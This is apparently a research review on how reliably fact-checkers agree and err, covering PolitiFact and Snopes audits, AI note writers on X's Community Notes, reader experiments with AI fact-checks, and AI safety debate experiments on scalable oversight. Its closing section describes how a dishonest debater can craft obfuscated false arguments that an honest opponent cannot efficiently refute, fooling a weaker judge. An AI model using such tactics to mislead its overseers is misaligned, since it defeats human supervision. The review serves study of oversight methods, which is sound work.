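Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, matters here because fact-checkers rate most statements false. If *A* is the share of statements on which they agree, and *C* is the share expected if each gave out the same mix of verdicts at random, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Suppose two fact-checkers rate the same 100 statements.

| | Second checker says false | Second checker says true |
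|---|---|---|
| First checker says false | 84 | 6 |
| First checker says true | 6 | 4 |

The two raters agree on 88 of 100 statements. Each says "false" 90% of the time, so by chance both would say "false" on 81% of statements and "true" on 1%. Chance agreement, *C*, is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If each had called half the statements false and they still agreed on 88, *C* would be 50% and kappa 0.76.

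In its basic form, kappa counts "false" against "mostly false" as a complete disagreement, just like "false" against "true". It also gives a perfect score to two people who make all the same mistakes.

### Comparisons of professional fact-checkers

PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker both rate statements by American politicians. PolitiFact's six ratings run from "true" to "pants on fire", while the *Post* gives up to four Pinocchios. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that both outlets had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false". The encyclopedia article *Fact checking* reports that, of the 77 statements Lim found in both outlets, 49 had the same rating and another 22 had close ratings.

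An earlier version of Lim's paper drew more attention. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a kappa of 0.52 and calls this much too low for social science. The paper also said that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, traced that figure to how Lim merged the ratings. Lim converted both scales to five points and then split them in half, so neighboring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. On the five-point scale, no statement had the top rating from one outlet and either of the two lowest from the other. Poynter hosts an international network of fact-checkers, so it has an interest in the matter, but its objection follows from Lim's own table.

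Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, took 513 statements that Donald Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated "half true" or worse. They found 77.4% of them in a *Washington Post* database of false and misleading statements, and report almost complete agreement on whether a statement was false. But the database leaves out anything the *Post* judged true, so every match had to count as agreement. The *Post* may have checked some of the missing statements and judged them true.

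Two of their other tests could have revealed disagreement between fact-checkers. Only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true" appeared in the *Post*'s database, although the search matched only identical wording. Of the statements in a sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, FactCheck.org had also checked 21, and Snopes had checked eight of those 21. Neither disagreed with PolitiFact about the truth of any of them, but with only 21 statements, the real rate of disagreement could be as high as about 13%.

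The outlets agreed less on how false a statement was. For 109 statements that both rated, PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the ratings differed, they were usually one step apart. One of the larger differences was over Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated it "half true" because Trump had once received an award for donating land.

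Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes on a much larger scale. A program searched more than 22,000 articles for similar claims and found 749 Snopes articles that matched a PolitiFact article. The two sites gave the same rating in 521 of these cases (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

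| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "satire" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact were checking a claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "mostly true", while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it "mostly false".

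One conflict in 749 overstates how well the fact-checkers agree, though. In 57 cases the program had paired claims that weren't the same, such as "five people died" and "only one person died" in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Some of the 521 apparent agreements may be mismatches too. A difference in focus can also be a disagreement about what matters. Snopes rated the claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise as "false". PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the members' office budgets had gone up.

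*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found more disagreement among three professional fact-checkers, who researched the same 207 news articles and called each one true, misleading or false, or said they couldn't tell. All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed for 42.0%, and all three differed for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters after correcting for chance, was 0.38. The fact-checkers' ratings on a finer scale of accuracy had an average correlation of 0.69 for nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for political ones.

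### Why the conclusions differ

The three studies found similar rates of identical ratings, though Lee and colleagues sound much more reassuring than Lim or Allen and colleagues. The rate was 64% in Lim's counts and 70% for Snopes and PolitiFact in the study by Lee and colleagues. In the study by Allen and colleagues, two of the three fact-checkers, picked at random, would agree on about 63% of the articles. These rates are close partly by coincidence, because the scales differ. Still, the studies differ mainly in how the researchers treated the remaining third. Lim's earlier version counted some near misses as opposite ratings, while Lee and colleagues explained away nearly all the differences.

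The studies also covered different material. Fact-checking outlets choose which claims to check, and mostly choose doubtful ones. PolitiFact rated only 11% of its claims "true" or "mostly true" in the period that Lee and colleagues studied. An outlet can also skip a claim that is too unclear to rate. Allen's fact-checkers had to rate every article Facebook supplied. Facebook's algorithms had picked those articles partly because they seemed likely to be misleading.

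The overlap between outlets also depends on the denominator. Lim's 77 shared statements are about 24% of the *Post*'s fact-checks in that period but less than 7% of PolitiFact's. Markowitz and colleagues found a much larger overlap because the *Post* had tried to list every false statement Trump made as president, more than 30,000 in all.

These results suggest that professional fact-checkers rarely reach opposite verdicts on a straightforward claim that both have chosen to check. A single rating from the middle of a scale is much less dependable, since another competent fact-checker could easily have chosen an adjacent rating.

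### Claims without a right rating

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue that fact-checkers treat political facts as unambiguous when they are open to interpretation. They also criticize fact-checkers for rating predictions, which nobody can yet verify, and for giving a single rating to statements that contain several facts. On their view, many political claims have no definite truth value, so a fact-checker can't get them right or wrong.

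In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organizations that don't check facts regularly, and had generalized too far. Amazeen also presented evidence that fact-checkers' verdicts are highly consistent. Uscinski (2015) answered that shared political bias could explain this consistency as easily as shared access to the truth.

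Uscinski is right that agreement alone can't decide between the two explanations. Markowitz and colleagues tried to address bias by repeating part of their analysis for President Biden's first 100 days, when the *Post* covered 6 of 11 statements that PolitiFact had faulted. But that comparison looks at which statements the outlets chose, so it can't reveal a bias they share. The philosophical objection is weaker for plain claims, such as whether congressional salaries rose in 2022, because a fact-checker of any politics can check them against the record.

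The practices that Uscinski and Butler criticize are fairly common. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, examined a random sample of 858 fact-checks. In 279 (33%), PolitiFact gave one rating to a statement that contained several claims. If a politician calls an opponent an ex-convict and an immigrant, readers can't tell from a rating of "half true" which part is true. In 92 cases, some of which may be among the 279, PolitiFact rated a claim that the researchers considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague remark.

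Deciding what is uncheckable also takes judgment. The two researchers sometimes agreed that a claim was uncheckable but disagreed about why, so they merged 15 categories, including opinions and moral values, into one. A verdict on such a claim is best treated as contested, because counting it as correct or mistaken assumes an answer that may not exist.

### Few counts of outright mistakes

None of these audits counts the factual mistakes in published fact-checks or the corrections outlets have issued. Nieminen and Sankari chose not to assess whether PolitiFact's ratings were right. For *Studying the Work of External Assessors Behind Fact-Checking Organizations*, Gehrke and Heinrich (2026) interviewed 16 people who assess or advise on fact-checking organizations, and they note that little is known about how such assessments work.

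Markowitz and colleagues made one small test of the outlets' accuracy. The four researchers independently checked 10 statements that both outlets had already covered, without consulting any published fact-check. All four agreed on eight. On the other two, three reached the same verdict and the fourth thought the evidence too ambiguous to call the statement false. The researchers regard this as confirmation of the published verdicts, but with only 10 statements, the outlets' true error rate could be as high as 26% even if none of those verdicts was wrong.

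Counting corrections would help, but the count would include only mistakes that somebody noticed and the outlet admitted. An outlet that readily corrects itself could therefore look worse than one that ignores complaints.

### People who check AI text

Experiments with planted errors measure people's accuracy more directly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level expertise to check AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included 143 with known answers, of which 120 contained a planted error and 23 were sound. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

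The fact-checkers judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim. They missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many sound claims they rejected. Code reviewers hired by OpenAI also missed many inserted bugs, so the problem isn't limited to long reports.

The specialists then saw an AI agent's verdict and evidence for each claim and could change their own verdicts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for this first round.

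| Before the specialist saw the AI's verdict | Specialist right afterwards | Specialist wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right, AI right | 64 | 0 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 32 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 16 |

The AI's evidence led specialists to change 4 of their 87 correct verdicts to wrong ones (a harm rate of about 5%) and to correct 32 of their 56 wrong verdicts (a recovery rate of 57%). Accuracy rose to 80.4%, but when the specialist and the AI had both been wrong at first, nobody found the right answer in that round. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised accuracy to 90.9%.

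The improvement is large, but part of it may come from looking at the same claims again. A tendency to doubt claims would also raise scores on this test, because 84% of the known-answer claims were false. Only 23 claims were sound, too few to give a good estimate of how often the specialists raised false alarms.

Other audits find that people overlook errors in AI text. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), the first people to check medical text missed major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed, though the later reviewers did not always agree. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked an older dataset in which people had explained the errors in each text, and found that the explanations often left errors out. For the recheck, a language model proposed possible errors, and people accepted or rejected them.

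How well annotators agree depends heavily on whether they have to find the evidence themselves. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two new annotators relabeled 50 claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. But the new annotators were given the passage the original judgment was based on, so the test shows that people read a passage in the same way, not whether the first annotators had overlooked a better source.

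Agreement was lower in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), where two people labeled claims from AI answers in three ways. They agreed on 78% to 84% of the claims, depending on the label, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.64. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, also raised false alarms. Where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

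### Errors that editors add to machine translations

Professional editors also correct AI output when they revise machine translations, a task called post-editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had three commercial systems translate English abstracts about language technology into French. Experts in the field and a mixed group of translators, linguists and students then edited the results. The researchers compared both groups' edits of 24 translations and labeled what happened to individual passages.

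| What happened to the passage | Field experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong, changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong, left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct, changed to another correct version | 99 | 49 |
| Correct, made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The experts spoiled 33 correct passages (6.8% of the labeled passages) and the translators spoiled 26 (6.0%). The true harm rates would be lower, because these counts leave out the correct text that editors did not touch.

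When the experts altered a correct passage, they made it wrong 25% of the time, and the translators did so 35% of the time. A quarter of the 131 errors in the experts' finished texts were ones they had introduced.

Editing still did much more good than harm. The experts corrected 72% of the errors, almost eight for each one they added, and the translators corrected 54%, more than seven for each one they added. On a 100-point quality scale, the average translation rose from 62 to 87 after the experts' edits and to 78 after the translators'. Many of the experts were working on their own publications, which must have made errors easier to spot. There were only four translators, so their results may reflect those individuals more than translators in general.

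Smaller studies had similar results. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) reports that editors changed translations that were already adequate and fluent. They also missed some machine errors, including one that changed the name of a piece of software. In *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak speaker judged that 30 machine translations needed edits, but other annotators thought that only 14 of them did. Nearly all the edits they assessed improved the text, but one made it worse by repeating a word. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that human editing reduced the total number of errors, and that editors changed machine translations more than human ones. This may be because unfamiliar phrasing makes errors in machine text easier to notice. Editors might also change phrasing only because it is unfamiliar.

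### Human verdicts as ground truth

When annotators miss errors, a good critic appears to raise false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false. The annotators mark 60 of these as false, a recall similar to that of the DeepFact specialists, and also wrongly mark 18 of the 900 true claims as false. A perfect critic would report only the 100 false claims, and all of them. Judged by the annotators' labels, 40 of its reports would be false alarms and it would have missed 18 errors, so its measured precision would be 60% and its recall 77%. A critic that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score 100% on both.

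Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed proofs that graders had passed but strong verifiers had rejected, and found that most of the rejections had identified a real problem. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) selected 344 of 1,749 items from fact-checking benchmarks because a model's verdict differed from the human label. It classed only 68 as clear mistakes by the models, so most of the disputed labels were wrong or at least debatable.

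However, rechecking only the disputed labels creates its own bias. DeepFact-Eval, an AI fact-checker built by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, at first matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After reviewing the mismatches, the researchers put its accuracy at 94.7%. Such a review can only raise the score, because any claim that the model and the original annotator both got wrong still counts as a success. Also checking a random sample of the agreements would show how common these shared errors are.

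Labels corrected with an AI's help can also favor that AI. On the final labels of the DeepFact benchmark, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4%. SAFE, an older automatic fact-checker that splits answers into single facts and searches Google for each, scored 55.9% with the same underlying model. The specialists had revised those labels after reading evidence from DeepFact-Eval, which may have widened the gap, although DeepFact-Eval was probably the better checker because it reads whole documents instead of search snippets.

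Scores also depend on how many disputed items a test contains. Allen and colleagues asked ordinary Americans to rate the same articles from the headline and opening lines alone, then measured how well the average rating separated true articles from the rest. The AUROC was 90 to 92 for articles on which the three fact-checkers had agreed, but only 74 to 78 for the others. A single score for all the articles would have hidden this difference, and a critic tested only on the disputed articles would have looked much worse than one tested only on the others.

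## AI fact-checkers on live platforms and in experiments with readers

On social media, readers often see a correction before any professional has checked the claim. The largest live test of AI fact-checking is on X, where volunteers attach short corrections to posts through a program called Community Notes. X now lets AI systems write these notes too. According to the publication Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

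### How Community Notes decides what to show

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note, usually with links to sources. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. X does not simply average the votes. The algorithm uses people's past ratings to estimate their viewpoints, and fits each rating as

rating ≈ baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

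In practice, the viewpoint scale runs roughly from the political left to the right. If raters on the left like a note and raters on the right dislike it, the last term accounts for those ratings, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. If most raters on both sides like the note, their viewpoints explain little of the ratings and the score rises. X shows a note to everyone once its score passes a threshold, which effectively takes at least 10 ratings. Most notes never get enough ratings to be judged helpful or unhelpful.

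In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed letting language models write notes while human raters still decided which ones appeared. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025, according to its own team's account, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

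A new AI writer's 50 latest notes have to pass three automatic checks. At least 95% must have links that open, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will think each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion, and enough notes have to score well. These checks don't establish whether a note is true, or even whether the linked page supports it.

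Once admitted, a writer gets a daily quota based on its "hit rate", the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, as a share of all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An error in a note can therefore reduce the writer's quota only if raters notice it.

X's own AI writer is the biggest. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. It runs on versions of Grok, X's language model, and other models discard drafts that raters are unlikely to approve. It tracks incoming ratings and may delete a failing note after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but many bad notes are deleted before they can get a "not helpful" verdict, so the share of its notes with that verdict is a poor guide to how often it is wrong.

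### A field study of 1,614 AI notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and wrote one. It declined to write notes on 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to see them as misleading, and on another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings.

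| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Judged helpful and shown | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The difference was about the same among left-leaning raters as a group, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The difference also shrank toward both political extremes.

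Li and Bakker attribute the lower display rate to late posting. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

To test this explanation, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had the higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18. Slightly more of them passed the threshold for display, 2.40% against 1.89%, but that difference could be due to chance. Timing probably held the AI notes back, though the test doesn't show that it accounts for the whole gap.

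Bad notes can also escape rejection because they have too few ratings, since the algorithm needs about five before it can reject a note. Among notes that did get a verdict, raters rejected about 8% of the AI notes and 19% of the human ones. The human rejection rate in this group is 2.4 times the AI rate, instead of 3.7 times.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street of all 31,464 notes by AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, also found that AI notes were rejected less often than human notes (2.3% against 4.1%). But in that larger set, AI notes were shown to the public about twice as often as human notes (18.0% against 8.9%). The choice of posts may explain much of this difference. In Li and Bakker's study, 18.02% of human notes were displayed, about double the human average, which suggests that notes do better on posts that many users have already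 flagged.

### Helpful notes and true notes

These percentages don't measure the share of notes that were false, because raters can reject a true note as unnecessary or approve a false one that sounds fair and well sourced.

Li and Bakker's data include no direct count of errors, but raters can tag a note "incorrect" if they believe it is wrong and have marked it as not helpful or only somewhat helpful. On posts with both AI and human notes, they added the tag to 24.0% of such ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI notes did better on sources and tone, with raters calling them argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time, against 22.3% for human notes. The AI notes also drew fewer unfavorable ratings, so complaints about their accuracy were probably rarer overall.

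The AI writer's main weakness was correcting things that needed no correction. Raters chose "not needed" in 36.6% of the unfavorable ratings for AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street describes an AI note that correctly said a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, though the post was about the discussion there. Such notes are nitpicks rather than false alarms, but R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings that ended in "not needed".

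*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) checked accuracy more directly, using 1,268 notes on health, half of which raters had judged helpful. GPT-4.1 assessed whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully, and another model then judged helpfulness. Only 73% of the notes that raters had approved passed all three stages. The paper reports a 14.0% divergence between the raters' approval and the correctness check. That figure is not an exact count of false notes either, because notes can also fail the check for exaggeration or selective framing, and the judge was itself a model.

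Miller and colleagues cite a much more favorable result from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. The results may differ because the studies covered different topics or because the newer one used a stricter standard. People wrote the notes in both studies, before X admitted AI writers, so neither figure measures the error rate of AI notes.

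Some AI notes have been false, however. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, and an AI writer proposed a note that dated the video to 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the video was new and that raters never approved the note, so it did not appear under the post. But contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted. Raters also blocked an AI note that placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", apparently without accounting for his second term.

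### Human feedback on AI drafts

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises as contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 19,146 versions that Grok had written for 10,600 posts by early May.

About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Nearly half contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources, but only 1.2% of the suggestions that expressed personal values.

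On average, raters found the last version more helpful than the first, although scores often fell along the way. Better writing may not explain all of the rise. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so the scores partly compare different groups. X is also more likely to replace poorly rated drafts, and unusually low scores tend to rise when measured again.

De and colleagues did not measure whether the revisions removed factual errors or added new ones, so their data give no harm rate or recovery rate. Suggestions that disputed a claim were among those that raised helpfulness most. The resulting revisions may have removed errors, but Grok may also have dropped true claims that raters disliked. Suggestions with verifiable evidence did not raise scores significantly more than others, but the analysis covers only 285 revisions and could have missed a modest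 effect.

Few readers see collaborative notes. Only 1.8% of them earned helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of notes by people working alone. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all their versions.

### True posts that people doubt

Many users skip Community Notes and ask Grok directly whether a post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% sample of such requests from January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 posts true or false, and 51.4% of them true. If those ratings are roughly right, a checker that treated every questioned post as false would be wrong about half the time.

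Community Notes cannot reassure these readers because X displays only notes that mark a post as misleading. Contributors can also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, and they wrote 2,981 on posts in the sample, but AI writers cannot submit notes of this kind.

X displayed a critical note on roughly 150 (1.6%) of the posts that Grok had judged true. In each case Grok or the note was wrong, unless they were addressing different claims. Examining these conflicts could reveal false corrections, but not mistakes that Grok and the note share.

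Wack and Warren also had Perplexity, a rival AI system, judge a sample of the posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They cite an earlier test in which Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9% of posts, almost as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%).

Data from live platforms include material that laboratory tests leave out, such as breaking news, jokes, claims chosen by users, and drafts leaked in screenshots. But these data have no agreed answer key, so nobody can calculate how often the checkers are wrong. Experiments with headlines of known accuracy can measure both how often the checkers are wrong and how wrong verdicts affect readers.

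### What a false alarm does to readers

In the best-known experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false political headlines (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now very old, and some also saw fact-checks by people. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

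ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Its recall was 90% and its false-alarm rate was 20%, but with so few true headlines, the real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of participants who believed the headline was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the group that saw no fact-checks. Belief in false headlines was 9.12 points higher when ChatGPT was unsure about them. The first result rests on four headlines and the second on two, so both may partly reflect something particular about those stories.

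Overall, ChatGPT's verdicts did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues measured this ability as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. It fell by 4.5 points with ChatGPT, a change that could be due to chance, and rose by 18 points with human fact-checks. Nearly all of the human fact-checkers' advantage came from increasing belief in true headlines, only three of which ChatGPT had confirmed.

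Models improved only partly over the next year or so. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. If the 73% refers only to the claims it classified, it was correct on only about 42% of the whole set.

Newer checkers that search the web do much better on true claims. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*, built two from GPT-5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each used news sources from its own side and took that side's point of view. The left-leaning checker labeled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%, compared with 15% for ChatGPT 3.5. The checkers could also answer "unverifiable", so not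 all of the remaining true headlines were labeled false.

These figures probably overstate how well the checkers perform. All of the false headlines and 38% of the true ones came from fact-checking articles, and He and colleagues told the checkers to cite fact-checking sites where possible. A checker could often look up a published verdict, which it can't do with a claim that has just appeared.

The 705 participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, discussed it with a checker, and rated it again. In the first experiment they used both checkers, and in the second they chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

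| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the checker wrongly called a true headline false, readers' trust in it fell by about as much as it rose when the checker correctly called it true. Some of each change may come from being asked to reconsider, since nobody rated a headline twice without talking to a checker in between. But reconsidering alone can't explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

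If readers respond equally strongly to right and wrong verdicts, the overall effect depends mostly on how often the checker is right. If we apply the changes from the first experiment and ignore "unsure" answers, a checker that confirms 85% of true headlines and wrongly rejects 10% would raise average trust in true headlines by about 0.7 points. One that confirms 15% and rejects 20%, as ChatGPT 3.5 did, would lower it slightly. This difference in accuracy may explain much of why the newer experiment's results look so much better than the older one's.

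Participants generally moved toward the checker's verdict whether or not they thought the checker shared their political views. The main exception was true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. A correct verdict raised trust in these headlines less when the checker also seemed politically distant.

However, people usually keep their first judgment when an AI contradicts it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks that included judging headlines, spotting deepfakes and diagnosing skin cancer. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. This is compatible with the larger shifts that He and colleagues found, because trust can fall by a point without changing a yes-or-no decision.

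Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and the AI decide independently, and that a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settle any disagreement. Across the ten datasets, this raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over showing people the AI's advice. Accuracy rose because the AI was right 77% of the time and the tiebreakers often confirmed its correct answers. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than giving advice, because the tiebreakers, working alone, often made the same mistake as the AI.

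## Debate experiments: does an opposing critic mislead the judge?

People who believed a mistaken fact-check usually heard only from the fact-checker. In debate, a second AI system argues the other side. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues unopposed. In many experiments the consultant must defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

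A debater who wants to win has a reason to invent flaws in the other side's case, but the opponent has a reason to show that those flaws aren't real. Proponents of debate hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. For example, if a critic falsely says that a program fails on a certain input, the opponent can trace the program on that input and show that it works.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater may sincerely believe the false side and could then argue as well as an honest opponent. They tested four models on 145 moral and other subjective questions and found that the models were more persuasive when defending views they already held. This gives some support to the hope that honest debaters have an advantage, but the questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show that true claims win.

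### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The main theoretical objection is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that a dishonest debater can easily produce a false argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute. For example, if one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, the opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. If the opponent objects anyway, the judge cannot distinguish this justified objection from a false alarm.

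Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial answer in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover splits its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability, so the estimator doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that claim. The protocol protects an honest debater only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

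### Early experiments

The first experiments used hard questions about long reading passages. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for a right and a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate about a text the judge could not read. Khan and colleagues used a similar setup with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and used weaker models as judges.

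| Experiment | Could the judge see the evidence? | Did a debater have to defend a falsehood? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, 2022 | Not all of it | Yes | Debate did not improve accuracy |
| Michael, 2023 | No | Yes | Debate beat consultancy |
| Khan, 2024 | No | Yes | Debate beat consultancy |
| Kenton, 2024 | Yes, outside the reading questions | Usually, though in one version a debater chose its side | Smaller and less consistent gains |

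When the judge cannot see the text, a debater can help by quoting the right passage. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, which suggests that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than better checking. Forcing consultants to defend answers they would not have chosen can also make consultancy look worse than it is.

### A critic that may agree

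Elasky and colleagues removed both complications by showing the judge the whole problem and not assigning anyone a side to defend. A proposer wrote an answer, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Both then spoke in two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids.

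The main score was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing right answers and one for recognizing wrong ones. An F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has 75% accuracy. But its F1 is 86% for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 43%.

The last two columns of the table show the judge's mistakes as shares of all answers, first under consultancy and then under debate.

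| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
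| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

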